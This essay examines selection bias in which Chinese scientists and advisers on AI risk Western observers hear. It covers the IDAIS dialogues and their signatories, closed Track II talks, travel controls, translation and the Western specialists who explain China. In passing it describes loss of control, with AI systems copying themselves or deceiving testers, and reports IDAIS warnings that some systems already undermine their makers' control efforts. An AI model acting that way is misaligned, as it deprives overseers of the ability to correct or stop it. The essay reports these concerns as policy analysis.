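# Selection bias in the Chinese AI risk voices Western observers encounter

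## Which Chinese voices on AI risk reach Western observers?

Western governments, researchers and campaigners want to know whether China worries about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or comparable harm through misuse, accident or loss of control. Most of them cannot follow the debate in Chinese, and much of what they believe comes from a small group of Chinese scientists and policy advisers who attend international meetings on AI and sign joint statements there. For example, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, a Californian institute that campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, includes among its evidence the warnings of three scientists, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, who all regularly attend the same series of meetings. How much such people can tell outsiders about China depends on who they are and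 how the outsiders came to hear them.

Loss of control is the least familiar of the routes to catastrophe. It means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, for instance because it has copied itself to other computers or learned to deceive its testers. The worry is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match people across most kinds of mental work. AI scientists disagree about how likely any of this is. *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) points out that some policy specialists think the worry distracts from harms AI already causes.

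Translation can also mislead English readers, because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Only the context shows whether a speaker means a runaway AI, a hacked server or an unwelcome political post. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of China's first AI regulations, which covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes and required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations. These evaluations were meant to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' rights, but an English reader could mistake them for tests of dangerous capabilities.

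Diplomats call talks between governments Track I, talks that mix officials with private experts Track 1.5, and talks among private experts only Track II. China and the United States held their first Track I talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, supported by the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. The two presidents agreed in May 2026 to resume the talks, but Xiao (2026) complains in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years had by then passed without an official conversation. During that gap, most of the exchange took place through Track 1.5 and Track II. "Dialogue participants" here means the Chinese scientists and advisers who regularly attend Track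 1.5 and Track II meetings on AI or sign their joint statements.

An "unofficial" expert is more likely to have government ties in China than in America. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former US official, describes Track II as dialogue between former officials and experts without a government affiliation, but Chinese professors often have one. Sheehan notes that the government's advisory bodies are made up more of academics than company executives, and that Chinese academics have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers. A Chinese scholar can therefore attend a Track II dialogue as a private expert and also advise a ministry at home.

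Selection bias is the error that arises when the way an observer hears from people produces a sample that differs from the group the observer wants to know about. For example, someone who asks people leaving a gym how often they exercise will overestimate how much the town exercises, even if everyone answers honestly. Asking twice as many people there will not correct the error. The town is the target population, the group that the conclusion is about. For China, the target population might be AI researchers, senior officials or the whole public, and a sample that misleads about one of these groups may be adequate for another.

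### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best documented unofficial meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists started them in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua and a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page of the research group FAR.AI. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War prepared the ground for nuclear arms control.

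The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Signatories of the meeting's statement asked for coordinated global action on safety research and governance to prevent uncontrolled frontier AI development from posing "unacceptable risks to humanity".

The signatories became more specific in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, when they proposed red lines: nobody should develop AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their makers, or systems that help people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. On the second day they put the proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. According to the organisers' own account, in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

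In Venice, from 5 to 8 September 2024, the group described AI safety as a "global public good". It asked for international agreements and bodies to prepare for AI emergencies, fuller safety guarantees for advanced systems, and funding for safety research, including ways to verify what developers and states claim about their systems.

The fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, dealt with deception. Earlier statements had placed the danger mostly in the future, but the signatories now wrote that some existing systems show the ability and inclination to undermine their makers' safety and control efforts. They called for mandatory safety evaluations before and after release, red lines that an international body could help to verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes much of this as repeating earlier statements but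 interprets the use of the present tense as a sign of greater urgency.

The latest meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, was on a different subject again. The signatories warned that within a year non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states, and that biological misuse would soon follow. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text, which is much more detailed than the summaries from the earlier meetings. It covers testing before release, identity checks for users of the most dangerous models, and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The signatories also want governments and developers to set thresholds beyond which a model's release must wait, through legal agreements as well as voluntary commitments. They think this matters most for open-weight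 models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI release leading models this way, so Yao and Zhang endorsed a measure that could cost Chinese industry a good deal.

Loss of control is the main theme of the Shanghai statement, but the London statement mentions it only as a more distant danger. The London signatories may have chosen a subject on which governments could act. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation between Beijing and Washington. All five statements were negotiated with foreign colleagues and aimed at governments, so they may not show what Chinese scientists fear most.

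It is harder to establish whether governments listen. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Ya-Qin Zhang states that many governments, including China's, have used the IDAIS statements as a reference for policy. Zhang is a founder of the forum, and his remark is more a claim of influence than proof of it. There is better evidence of access to officials. Concordia AI reports that, around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Yao and the British-Canadian AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo.

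### Who signs

IDAIS publishes its signatories' names and positions, so outsiders can count them. The table covers the four statements from 2023 to 2025 and includes every signatory who worked mainly in mainland China, plus Fu Ying, a retired Chinese diplomat for whom the lists give no position. It excludes Chinese scientists at foreign institutions and signatories from Singapore. It counts Ya-Qin Zhang as a signatory of the Venice statement because FAR.AI's version of the list marks him as one, although IDAIS's own version omits him.

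| Main post | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| State-backed institute or laboratory | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Company | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Think tank under a ministry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ministry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Armed forces | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **All** | 4 | 13 | 12 | 15 | 25 |
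| Signed more than once (by meeting: had signed before) | – | 4 | 8 | 7 | 11 |

Twenty-five people supplied 44 signatures. Six of them (Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zeng Yi and Zhang HongJiang) supplied 20. Fourteen have signed only once.

Some of these classifications are judgement calls. Yao and two younger colleagues count under universities, although they also work at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. Tang Jie counts under companies because he is chief scientist of the AI developer Zhipu, but he is also a Tsinghua professor. The count by university is more striking, with six of the 25 holding posts at Tsinghua and accounting for 15 of the 44 signatures.

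No signatory was a serving ministry official or had a listed military post. The closest institution to a ministry was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, which had two signatories in Shanghai and none before. The signatories included an investor and people from Zhipu, ByteDance, StepFun and the security firm RealAI, but nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot AI. Guest and Williams (2024) had already remarked in *Topics for track IIs* that they knew of few leaders of Chinese AI companies who had spoken of catastrophic risk, compared with their American counterparts.

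The absence of Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning from all four lists is odder. Gao, who heads a large AI laboratory, and Zheng, a former university president, have each briefed the Politburo on AI, Gao at a formal study session and Zheng in April 2025. Both have warned in China about AI that improves itself, so their absence may not reflect a difference of opinion. Still, the signatories whom foreigners meet at IDAIS do not include the two scientists whose briefings of top party leaders are best documented.

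Lists of signatories are also an imperfect record of who attended. IDAIS names Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent people at the Shanghai meeting but does not list him as a signatory.

### The people who recur

Andrew Yao is probably the most influential of these voices. He was born in China and spent thirty years at leading American universities, where he did the work that won him the Turing Award. In 2004 he returned to become a dean at Tsinghua, where he founded the "Yao Class", a very selective programme whose graduates have started leading AI companies. He now heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI. Sheehan considers him perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China.

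Ya-Qin Zhang reached Western observers through his business career. He earned his doctorate in Washington, spent years at Microsoft, ran Baidu, and then became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He and Yao were senior advisers to the scientific report on AI safety that the British government commissioned and Bengio led.

Xue Lan is a scholar of technology policy with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in the United States. He is dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's international graduate school, and directs the university's Institute for AI International Governance. He has the clearest advisory role of the group. He chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which in 2021 issued ethical norms requiring that AI always stay under human control, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council,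 China's cabinet. He also speaks to foreigners in terms they find agreeable. In an English-language interview on his institute's website, he rejects the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between China and the United States and proposes joint work on safety standards and emergency protocols.

Fu Ying is a former diplomat, not a scientist. She served as ambassador to Australia and the United Kingdom, then as vice minister of foreign affairs. She has signed every IDAIS statement from the Beijing statement through the Shanghai one.

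Zeng Yi directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Unlike the returnees, he has made his career in Beijing, but he has extensive foreign connections. He sat on the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI, and he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report on managing frontier risk for the World Internet Conference, a forum that China's internet regulator organises, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Zhang HongJiang, the last of the six, was founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Three signatories in all have come from this research institute.

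The same people also appear outside IDAIS. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international research agenda for AI safety, has a 14-member steering committee. Five of the members work in China: Yao, Xue, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zhou Bowen and Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI. Yao, Zeng and Tse also signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, about dangers at the intersection of AI and the life sciences. Tse's organisation also writes the English-language newsletter from which many foreigners learn about AI safety in China, including the Shanghai meeting.

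China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes also draws on the circle. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, is more a coalition of existing institutions than an agency. According to the Carnegie Endowment, its purpose is to represent China abroad as well as to advise the government. Fu, Yao and Xue are among its leading figures. A Western visitor might hear Yao at IDAIS, read his views in a joint statement and then meet him as a representative of the association, but all three impressions would come from the same person.

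Other prominent Chinese experts have a different outlook. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the profiles of the two who joined the UN's new scientific panel on AI lean towards industrial use and capacity-building.

### Talks behind closed doors

IDAIS is unusual in publishing names. The longest-running of the other AI dialogues is a Track II series on AI in war and national security between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). It began in October 2019, according to Xu (2025), *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*. At the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, participants compared what each side means by "loss of control", worked through scenarios in which AI systems behave inconsistently, and discussed AI and nuclear weapons. More than 30 people attended, and Tsinghua CISS's *The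 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names two of them: Da Wei, the centre's director, and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official.

Both sides chose to keep the talks discreet, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, partly to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. This is a sensible way to run such talks, but it means outsiders can't check who speaks for China in them. Nor can they check who spoke for China at a workshop on AI crises that Concordia AI, two Tsinghua institutes and several Western partners held alongside Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025. Its rules allowed participants to repeat what they had heard but not who had said it.

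Some organisers are more open about who takes part. The *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, lists both delegations by name. The agreement came from a dialogue series that held its eighth meeting in October 2025, though catastrophic risk is not its main focus. A broader Track 1.5 dialogue, with the Asia Society among the American participants, included AI on its agenda in Beijing in August 2026. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) identifies the Chinese side only as government agencies, local authorities and think tanks.

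No complete count of these meetings exists. Between 2022 and May 2024, China and Western countries held eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues focused on AI. Xiao wrote in September 2026 that the number of Track II dialogues was growing but gave no figure. IDAIS and the Brookings–Tsinghua series alone had met a total of 18 times by April 2026.

The closed meetings also draw on somewhat different people from the open ones. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) reports that most participants in Track II talks on AI come from foreign policy and the military, and that few are technical experts or industry representatives. Sun works at the Tsinghua centre that hosts the Brookings series and is well placed to know, but the paper gives no numbers and does not separate the Chinese participants from the American. If its description holds for the Chinese side as well, the officers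 and strategists missing from the IDAIS lists do talk to Americans about AI, but in meetings where almost none of the participants are publicly named.

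## What decides which Chinese voices are heard?

A Western visitor can leave a meeting in Beijing with a false picture of Chinese opinion for three reasons. The people in the room may differ from the group the visitor wants to know about. They may be typical of that group but choose their words to suit foreigners, or the authorities at home. Or they may speak frankly, but the visitor later remembers mainly what he hoped to hear. Only the first is selection bias in the strict sense. Meeting more people does not solve the second problem, because outsiders can check tailored words only against what the same speakers tell Chinese audiences, and the third requires a transcript of the meeting.

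### Who gets into the room

Dialogues on catastrophic AI risk attract people who think the subject is worth discussing. A Chinese computer scientist who considers runaway AI a fantasy has little reason to spend several days discussing it at an English country house, and even less to sign a statement about it afterwards. This must push the views heard towards concern, but outsiders can't tell how far, because organisers don't publish the names of people who declined. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) offers indirect evidence. It traces the concern to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s and describes those who share it as still a minority in Chinese AI policy in 2025.

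Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes it as plausible that some Chinese experts comment on AI safety largely to place themselves in a global class of farsighted scientists, especially those whose engagement is recent and limited. By that standard, the 14 people who have signed only one IDAIS statement are weaker evidence of conviction than the few who have signed more than one.

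Working English is almost a requirement for being heard in the West, and four of the six most frequent signatories have lived in English-speaking countries. Their university, Tsinghua, began under American educational influence, and about 80 per cent of the students on its Schwarzman programme, which Xue heads, come from outside China. The engineers who build Chinese models have a different background. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that much of the country's AI elite emerged only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, mostly inside technology giants and start-ups. The need for English therefore favours senior professors over younger engineers.

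Its effect on opinions is less certain. Years in America may well introduce a scientist to Western arguments about AI risk, but people who stayed in China can read them too. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a collection of more than 60 mainland media items about four recent Western essays, many of them urgent and credible summaries. English may have more effect on whether foreigners hear a worried scientist than on whether a scientist becomes worried.

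Organisers then choose among the people they know, or know of. When the American senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on existential risk from AI, the Chinese academics on it were Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Someone who has already performed well before foreigners is a safe choice for the next event, so the same people keep being invited. *Eight Days in China* (White, 2026) describes a quite different group of acquaintances, made up of founders, engineers and investors in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou. White had hosted Chinese researchers at a conference on PyTorch, the open-source software for building AI models, and had spent several years building these relationships. The people he met over a week of meals and conversations are no more a random sample than the participants in IDAIS, but they are probably biased towards those who want to talk about products.

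The agenda also affects who is worth inviting. Guest and Williams recommended that Track II organisers favour topics unlikely to reveal what either country's AI can do, such as testing practices and international red lines. They added that AI developers may be wary of letting staff attend in case they disclose the company's internal progress. Both considerations favour inviting governance scholars over the people who train the models. Less is known about the influence of money. The Safe AI Forum avoids an obvious conflict of interest by refusing funds from corporate AI laboratories, but any funder who pays for a dialogue on catastrophic risk has already chosen its subject, which largely determines who is invited.

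Governments also choose whom to invite. China was not among the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when it met in San Francisco in November 2024, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) collects competing explanations: Chinese bureaucracy may have moved too slowly, the hosts may have wanted only like-minded partners, or officials in Beijing may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited. American law is another obstacle. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on the US government's Entity List, a register of organisations subject to export restrictions, and Singer and colleagues think this could hinder contact with it.

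### Permission to travel

China's own travel rules affect who can attend meetings abroad. The authorities have for years held the passports of some academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026). In 2026 they extended the controls to private AI companies. *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that leading AI staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before going abroad.

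New State Council rules followed on 15 September, allowing exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to the country's "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Sources in 吳's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the reporting, stress that these are not blanket bans. But the restrictions give officials a veto over who speaks to foreigners abroad, and scientists who want to keep travelling have a reason to be careful while abroad.

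The IDAIS signatory lists allow a rough test of whether exit controls affect which Chinese voices are heard, because two of the four meetings from 2023 to 2025 took place in China, where Chinese participants needed no exit permission. Company staff supplied six of the 28 Chinese signatures in Beijing and Shanghai but only one of the 16 at Oxford and Venice. Both signatories from the industry ministry's think tank also signed in China. Exit controls could explain this pattern, but it would fit equally well if executives were too busy to travel to Europe, and the numbers are small. Exit controls also cannot explain why nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba signed in Beijing or Shanghai.

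Military officers seem to attend closed talks but sign no public statements, which is harder to explain. The armed forces may tolerate private conversation more readily than a public signature, but there is not enough published evidence to tell.

### What participants can say

Professors who get permission to attend still face pressure from their universities when they return home. Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, as Singer and colleagues point out, and universities align their research priorities with national aims. Under this pressure, people may publicly state views they do not privately hold, which is called preference falsification, or, perhaps more often, leave out some of what they think.

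Omissions are hard to observe, but Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, pointed out one of his own. In September 2026 he wrote on his personal blog that AI might lead to communism, with great productive power and better living standards for everyone, then broke off, saying he was worried the passage would not clear the censors. He stopped even though he was not speaking at a dialogue or criticising anybody in Beijing. The post appears in translation in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026).

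The Chinese coverage in the AI Frontiers study has a similar gap. Journalists passed on the Western warnings about advanced AI but often avoided the passages about Party control or competition between the United States and China. Evidently they may discuss the technology's dangers but not whether the Party can be trusted with it. If dialogue participants observe the same limit, they can express their real alarm about loss of control or terrorism while staying silent about the state's abuse of AI. A foreign listener may then conclude that rogue AI worries them most, even if state abuse worries them more.

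Logogram thinks it quite unlikely that the alarm itself is a performance for foreigners, and holds that what experts choose to say gives some indication of what they think. The participants' disagreements support this view. In February 2025 Fu Ying publicly defended open-source models against Bengio's warnings, arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Fourteen months later, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang endorsed release thresholds that would constrain open-weight models most. People following a single official script would be unlikely to disagree on a question that matters so much to Chinese industry.

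### Translation and the press

Chinese outlets quickly translate and analyse interviews with Western figures such as Sam Altman and Stuart Russell, but English readers seldom encounter Chinese public intellectuals on AI governance. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) makes this observation in its introduction to a translated panel discussion. Machine translation has since made Chinese texts easier to read, but outsiders still have to know which ones to look for, so they more easily find scientists who sign statements in English.

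The translation of a single phrase can also change how alarming a text sounds. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned of a 智能爆发. English readers saw this translated as "intelligence explosion", the established term for runaway AI self-improvement, but some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. The article warns about human survival under either reading, but it seems close to the Californian debate partly because of the phrase "intelligence explosion".

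Newspapers and magazines then choose which Chinese people to write about. The WIRED article *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too* came out of an AI conference in Beijing with sessions on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that do the research needed to produce more capable ones. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* drew on an opinion survey and found the public optimistic. Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic"), reported that China regards loss of control as a purely American problem. Press coverage therefore has no consistent bias except a preference for a simple national mood. The first two headlines could both be fair, since one is about experts at a conference and the other about the general public, but a reader who has seen only one of them won't know that the two groups differ.

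### What earlier dialogues can teach

Scholars of Track II diplomacy encountered these problems long before AI. In *Coalitions Across Conflict Lines* (1993), Herbert Kelman, a Harvard psychologist who ran workshops for influential Israelis and Palestinians, wrote that people who keep meeting across a conflict form a coalition of their own. They need this coalition to achieve anything, but if it becomes too close, their compatriots stop trusting them and they lose the influence that made them worth inviting. In the AI dialogues, the six people who supplied almost half of the Chinese IDAIS signatures are the most likely to run this risk. They probably also share a vocabulary with their foreign colleagues by now, so agreement at a fifth meeting is weaker evidence about China than agreement at a first.

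Herman Kraft's *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track Two Diplomacy in Southeast Asia* (2000) describes how institutes close to their governments could get ideas to ministers, but the same closeness limited how far they could depart from official positions. Xue Lan is in a similar position. His advisory work makes him worth hearing on what the State Council might accept, but it also means a foreigner should not expect him to attack its policy in public.

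Organisers can take some encouragement from Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a history of Soviet and Western scientists. The Soviet scientists who attended Pugwash and similar meetings needed official approval and were far from typical citizens, yet Evangelista found that some of them influenced Moscow's decisions on nuclear testing and missile defence. Their influence depended heavily on access to the leadership. Whether the Chinese scientists in the AI dialogues have comparable access is a separate question from whether they resemble their colleagues, and none of these three works covers it, since all predate the dialogues.

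### CnAISDA, an institution for foreigners

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) exists mainly to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents. After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, several well-connected Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai spent much of 2024 bidding for the role, and websites appeared that purported to represent a Chinese institute. In September 2024, Zeng Yi showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" in a speech at the United Nations. The association launched under the equivalent Chinese name in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris.

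The association brought together eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. DigiChina noticed that the list left out the safety institutes founded the year before in Beijing and Shanghai, one of which Zeng directs. Tsinghua supplied the association's address and telephone number. Fu Ying, its most prominent champion, wrote that it had government support, but in mid-2025 it was still unclear which department provided that support.

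CnAISDA gave foreign safety institutes someone to talk to, but it lacked most of what they had. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, while the British institute had more than 100 full-time employees and £50 million a year. The association did not test models, although some of its members did. Geopolitechs, whose author attended side events in Paris, described it as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body. The association's website was only in English.

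All three faults can arise here. Media reports called CnAISDA "China's AI Safety Institute", so a reader who knew the British institute would naturally imagine an agency with many testers. That is the listener's mistake, although the Paris programme encouraged it by describing the association as the Chinese equivalent.

Some of the wording is also tailored to the audience. "Safety" comes before "development" in the English name and after it in the Chinese one. The document from the Paris launch is a better test because it exists in both languages. The English version calls on governments and scientists to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warning of such systems, without mentioning thresholds. But it still refers to catastrophic and existential risks, so the founders did not reserve their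 strongest language for foreigners.

Singer and colleagues believe that the experts are sincere and that the government backs them mainly because it wants a part in global discussions. Beijing's willingness to let Yao and Xue represent it is some evidence that it tolerates their warnings, since it would otherwise have sent somebody else. It is much weaker evidence of how often their views prevail in debates within China.

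### Concordia AI as organiser and reporter

Concordia AI helps arrange meetings and reports on them in English. Its founder, Brian Tse, also explains China to Western audiences, as in Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview about the country's approach to AI development, safety and governance. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng helped write the international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio led. The two appeared together on Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), which the Council introduced by claiming that AI safety and governance are much more advanced in China than people generally appreciate.

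Researchers also depend on Concordia. Guest and Williams cited its report on AI safety in China for examples of Chinese company leaders who had warned of catastrophic risk, and they cited its survey of dialogues between China and the West. Such catalogues save a lot of work, but when two analysts draw on the same one, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Concordia's newsletter covers Chinese work on AI safety, so however long it grows, readers cannot tell from it how much other AI work there is, or how many Chinese researchers never think about safety. Nothing here suggests that its reporting is inaccurate, and it carries news that does not help the optimists, such as the industrial leanings of China's two members on the UN scientific panel. Concordia's double role also makes its judgement unusually important. If it overlooks a sceptical professor in Hefei, that professor may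 be missing from both the workshop and the newsletter.

### The specialists who explain China

Most Western readers never meet a dialogue participant. They hear about China from Western specialists, and journalists have to select those too. In September 2026 the American journalist Derek Thompson set out to learn whether China would slow down if America did. Much American AI strategy, he wrote, depends on the answer. People in the AI industry kept telling him they were not China experts and then defending a strategy that rested on claims about China. For *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), he spent two weeks calling and emailing a dozen specialists, read the primary sources they sent him, and arranged their answers under seven questions.

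Thompson's reporting was more careful than most journalism on the subject, but it still drew on a small group of experts. His sources included Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment; Jordan Schneider, who founded the newsletter ChinaTalk; and Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a research centre in Washington. He also quoted an essay that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab had published in ChinaTalk. Sheehan also explained China on a Center for Humane Technology podcast with Selina Xu, and the commentary on the *Qiushi* article cites his judgement of how strong the article's language was. Someone who follows all three may count Sheehan as three separate sources.

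Specialists are selected differently from participants in the dialogues. Thompson needed people who could answer in English within two weeks and whose names he or his contacts already knew, which favours staff of think tanks in Washington and writers with newsletters. Brookings' June 2026 podcast episode, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, also has an American host and two specialists on the American side. By contrast, three contributors to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) travelled to Shanghai for the World AI Conference, a large annual event where they could observe companies as well as professors, though only those that chose to exhibit or speak.

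Specialists who read Chinese can correct some of the errors that come from relying on the dialogues. Sheehan told Thompson that China's leaders see AI chiefly as a way to improve many industries and, unlike Americans, have not judged every development by whether it brings AGI closer. Readers would not learn this from the IDAIS statements. The specialists also disagree with one another. Chorzempa called himself an outlier for believing that Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people think. He cited the companies' declared goals and earnings calls, which are public, so readers can check them. When a specialist relies on private conversations in Beijing, readers cannot tell whether the unnamed Chinese source is someone new or one of the professors who signed the IDAIS statement in Venice.

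## How much of the optimistic case depends on these people?

Some critics think Western optimists have mistaken the views of a few well-travelled scientists, and similar-sounding official phrases, for Chinese opinion in general. A Chinese blogger made an early version of this charge in 2023, after some English-speaking readers took the Chinese internet regulator's proposed rules for generative AI as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to limit AI. The blogger told them that the rules were routine public relations and that nobody in China was discussing them, because people were too busy complaining that Baidu's chatbot was worse than ChatGPT. Chinese scientists have dealt with Western colleagues for years and know which words help get a paper published, so a statement of concern from Peking University need not mean that Chinese intellectuals share the concern. The blogger had also looked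 through the local forums on AI safety and found mostly expatriates and people living outside China, who repeated or translated Western ideas, usually in English.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, has argued along similar lines with more evidence. In mid-2025 he warned Western researchers against an "imagined convergence" with China on AI safety. He named Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, as well as Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. Clark had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Singer had pointed to a December 2024 pledge by 17 Chinese companies to test their models as a sign of surprising agreement between Chinese and American developers. Colville replied that ten of those companies had also contributed to a national standard on AI *anquan*,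 issued in March 2025, whose list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". In his view, the companies probably meant something similar by *anquan* when they signed the pledge.

He returned to the subject later that year, after the journal *Nature* ran an article urging other countries to follow China's lead on AI governance. This time the China Media Project warned readers not to be mesmerised by regulations and promises "amplified by well-connected groups" such as Concordia AI. Colville accepted that some Chinese scientists might sincerely want cooperation for the sake of safety, but he wrote that outsiders cannot assume the government shares their convictions, or that the scientists could push back if it did not. Unlike the blogger, who doubted that the scientists meant what they wrote, Colville doubts that their sincerity makes much difference.

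### Objections to the charge

The blogger's readers objected at once. One complained that the blogger gave almost no evidence, such as articles from Chinese newspapers, for a series of factual claims. Another, who had not lived in China since 2015, said a Chinese magazine had recently interviewed them about AI safety, and that the interview drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. The blogger had also begged people never to translate a piece of fan fiction popular among Western AI safety enthusiasts, saying Chinese readers would find it embarrassing. A reader pointed out that a Chinese translation already existed and had good reviews.

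The exchange about the forums did more damage. When a reader asked for links, the blogger answered that the forums were invitation-only and mostly made up of expatriates, and that finding native Chinese discussions would take more digging. This is also selection bias, because someone who looks for Chinese concern about AI in private, mostly expatriate forums will conclude that the concern is foreign, whatever Chinese people are writing elsewhere. Logogram collected scientists' statements from Chinese platforms. To the suspicion that the scientists were performing for foreigners, Logogram replies that most of the statements were in Chinese and many came from events with exclusively Chinese audiences.

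Some of the blogger's own answers also weaken the charge. Colleagues who heard about AI risk didn't dismiss it. They found it interesting and would have considered changing jobs if a company working on it paid well, but they went back to work. When asked how new ideas reach the Party, the blogger listed expert opinion first and also mentioned the general mood among scientists in a field. If that is right, a few eminent scientists could matter a great deal even if their views don't represent those of their colleagues.

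Another reader argued that Chinese motives hardly matter. If the Party fears that powerful AI would threaten its rule, it might agree to limits without believing the arguments about human extinction. The blogger disagreed, saying that China wants to win in AI and that a country that stops while it is behind has lost. Neither relied on testimony from dialogue participants, so at least one version of the optimistic case doesn't depend on the people who attend IDAIS.

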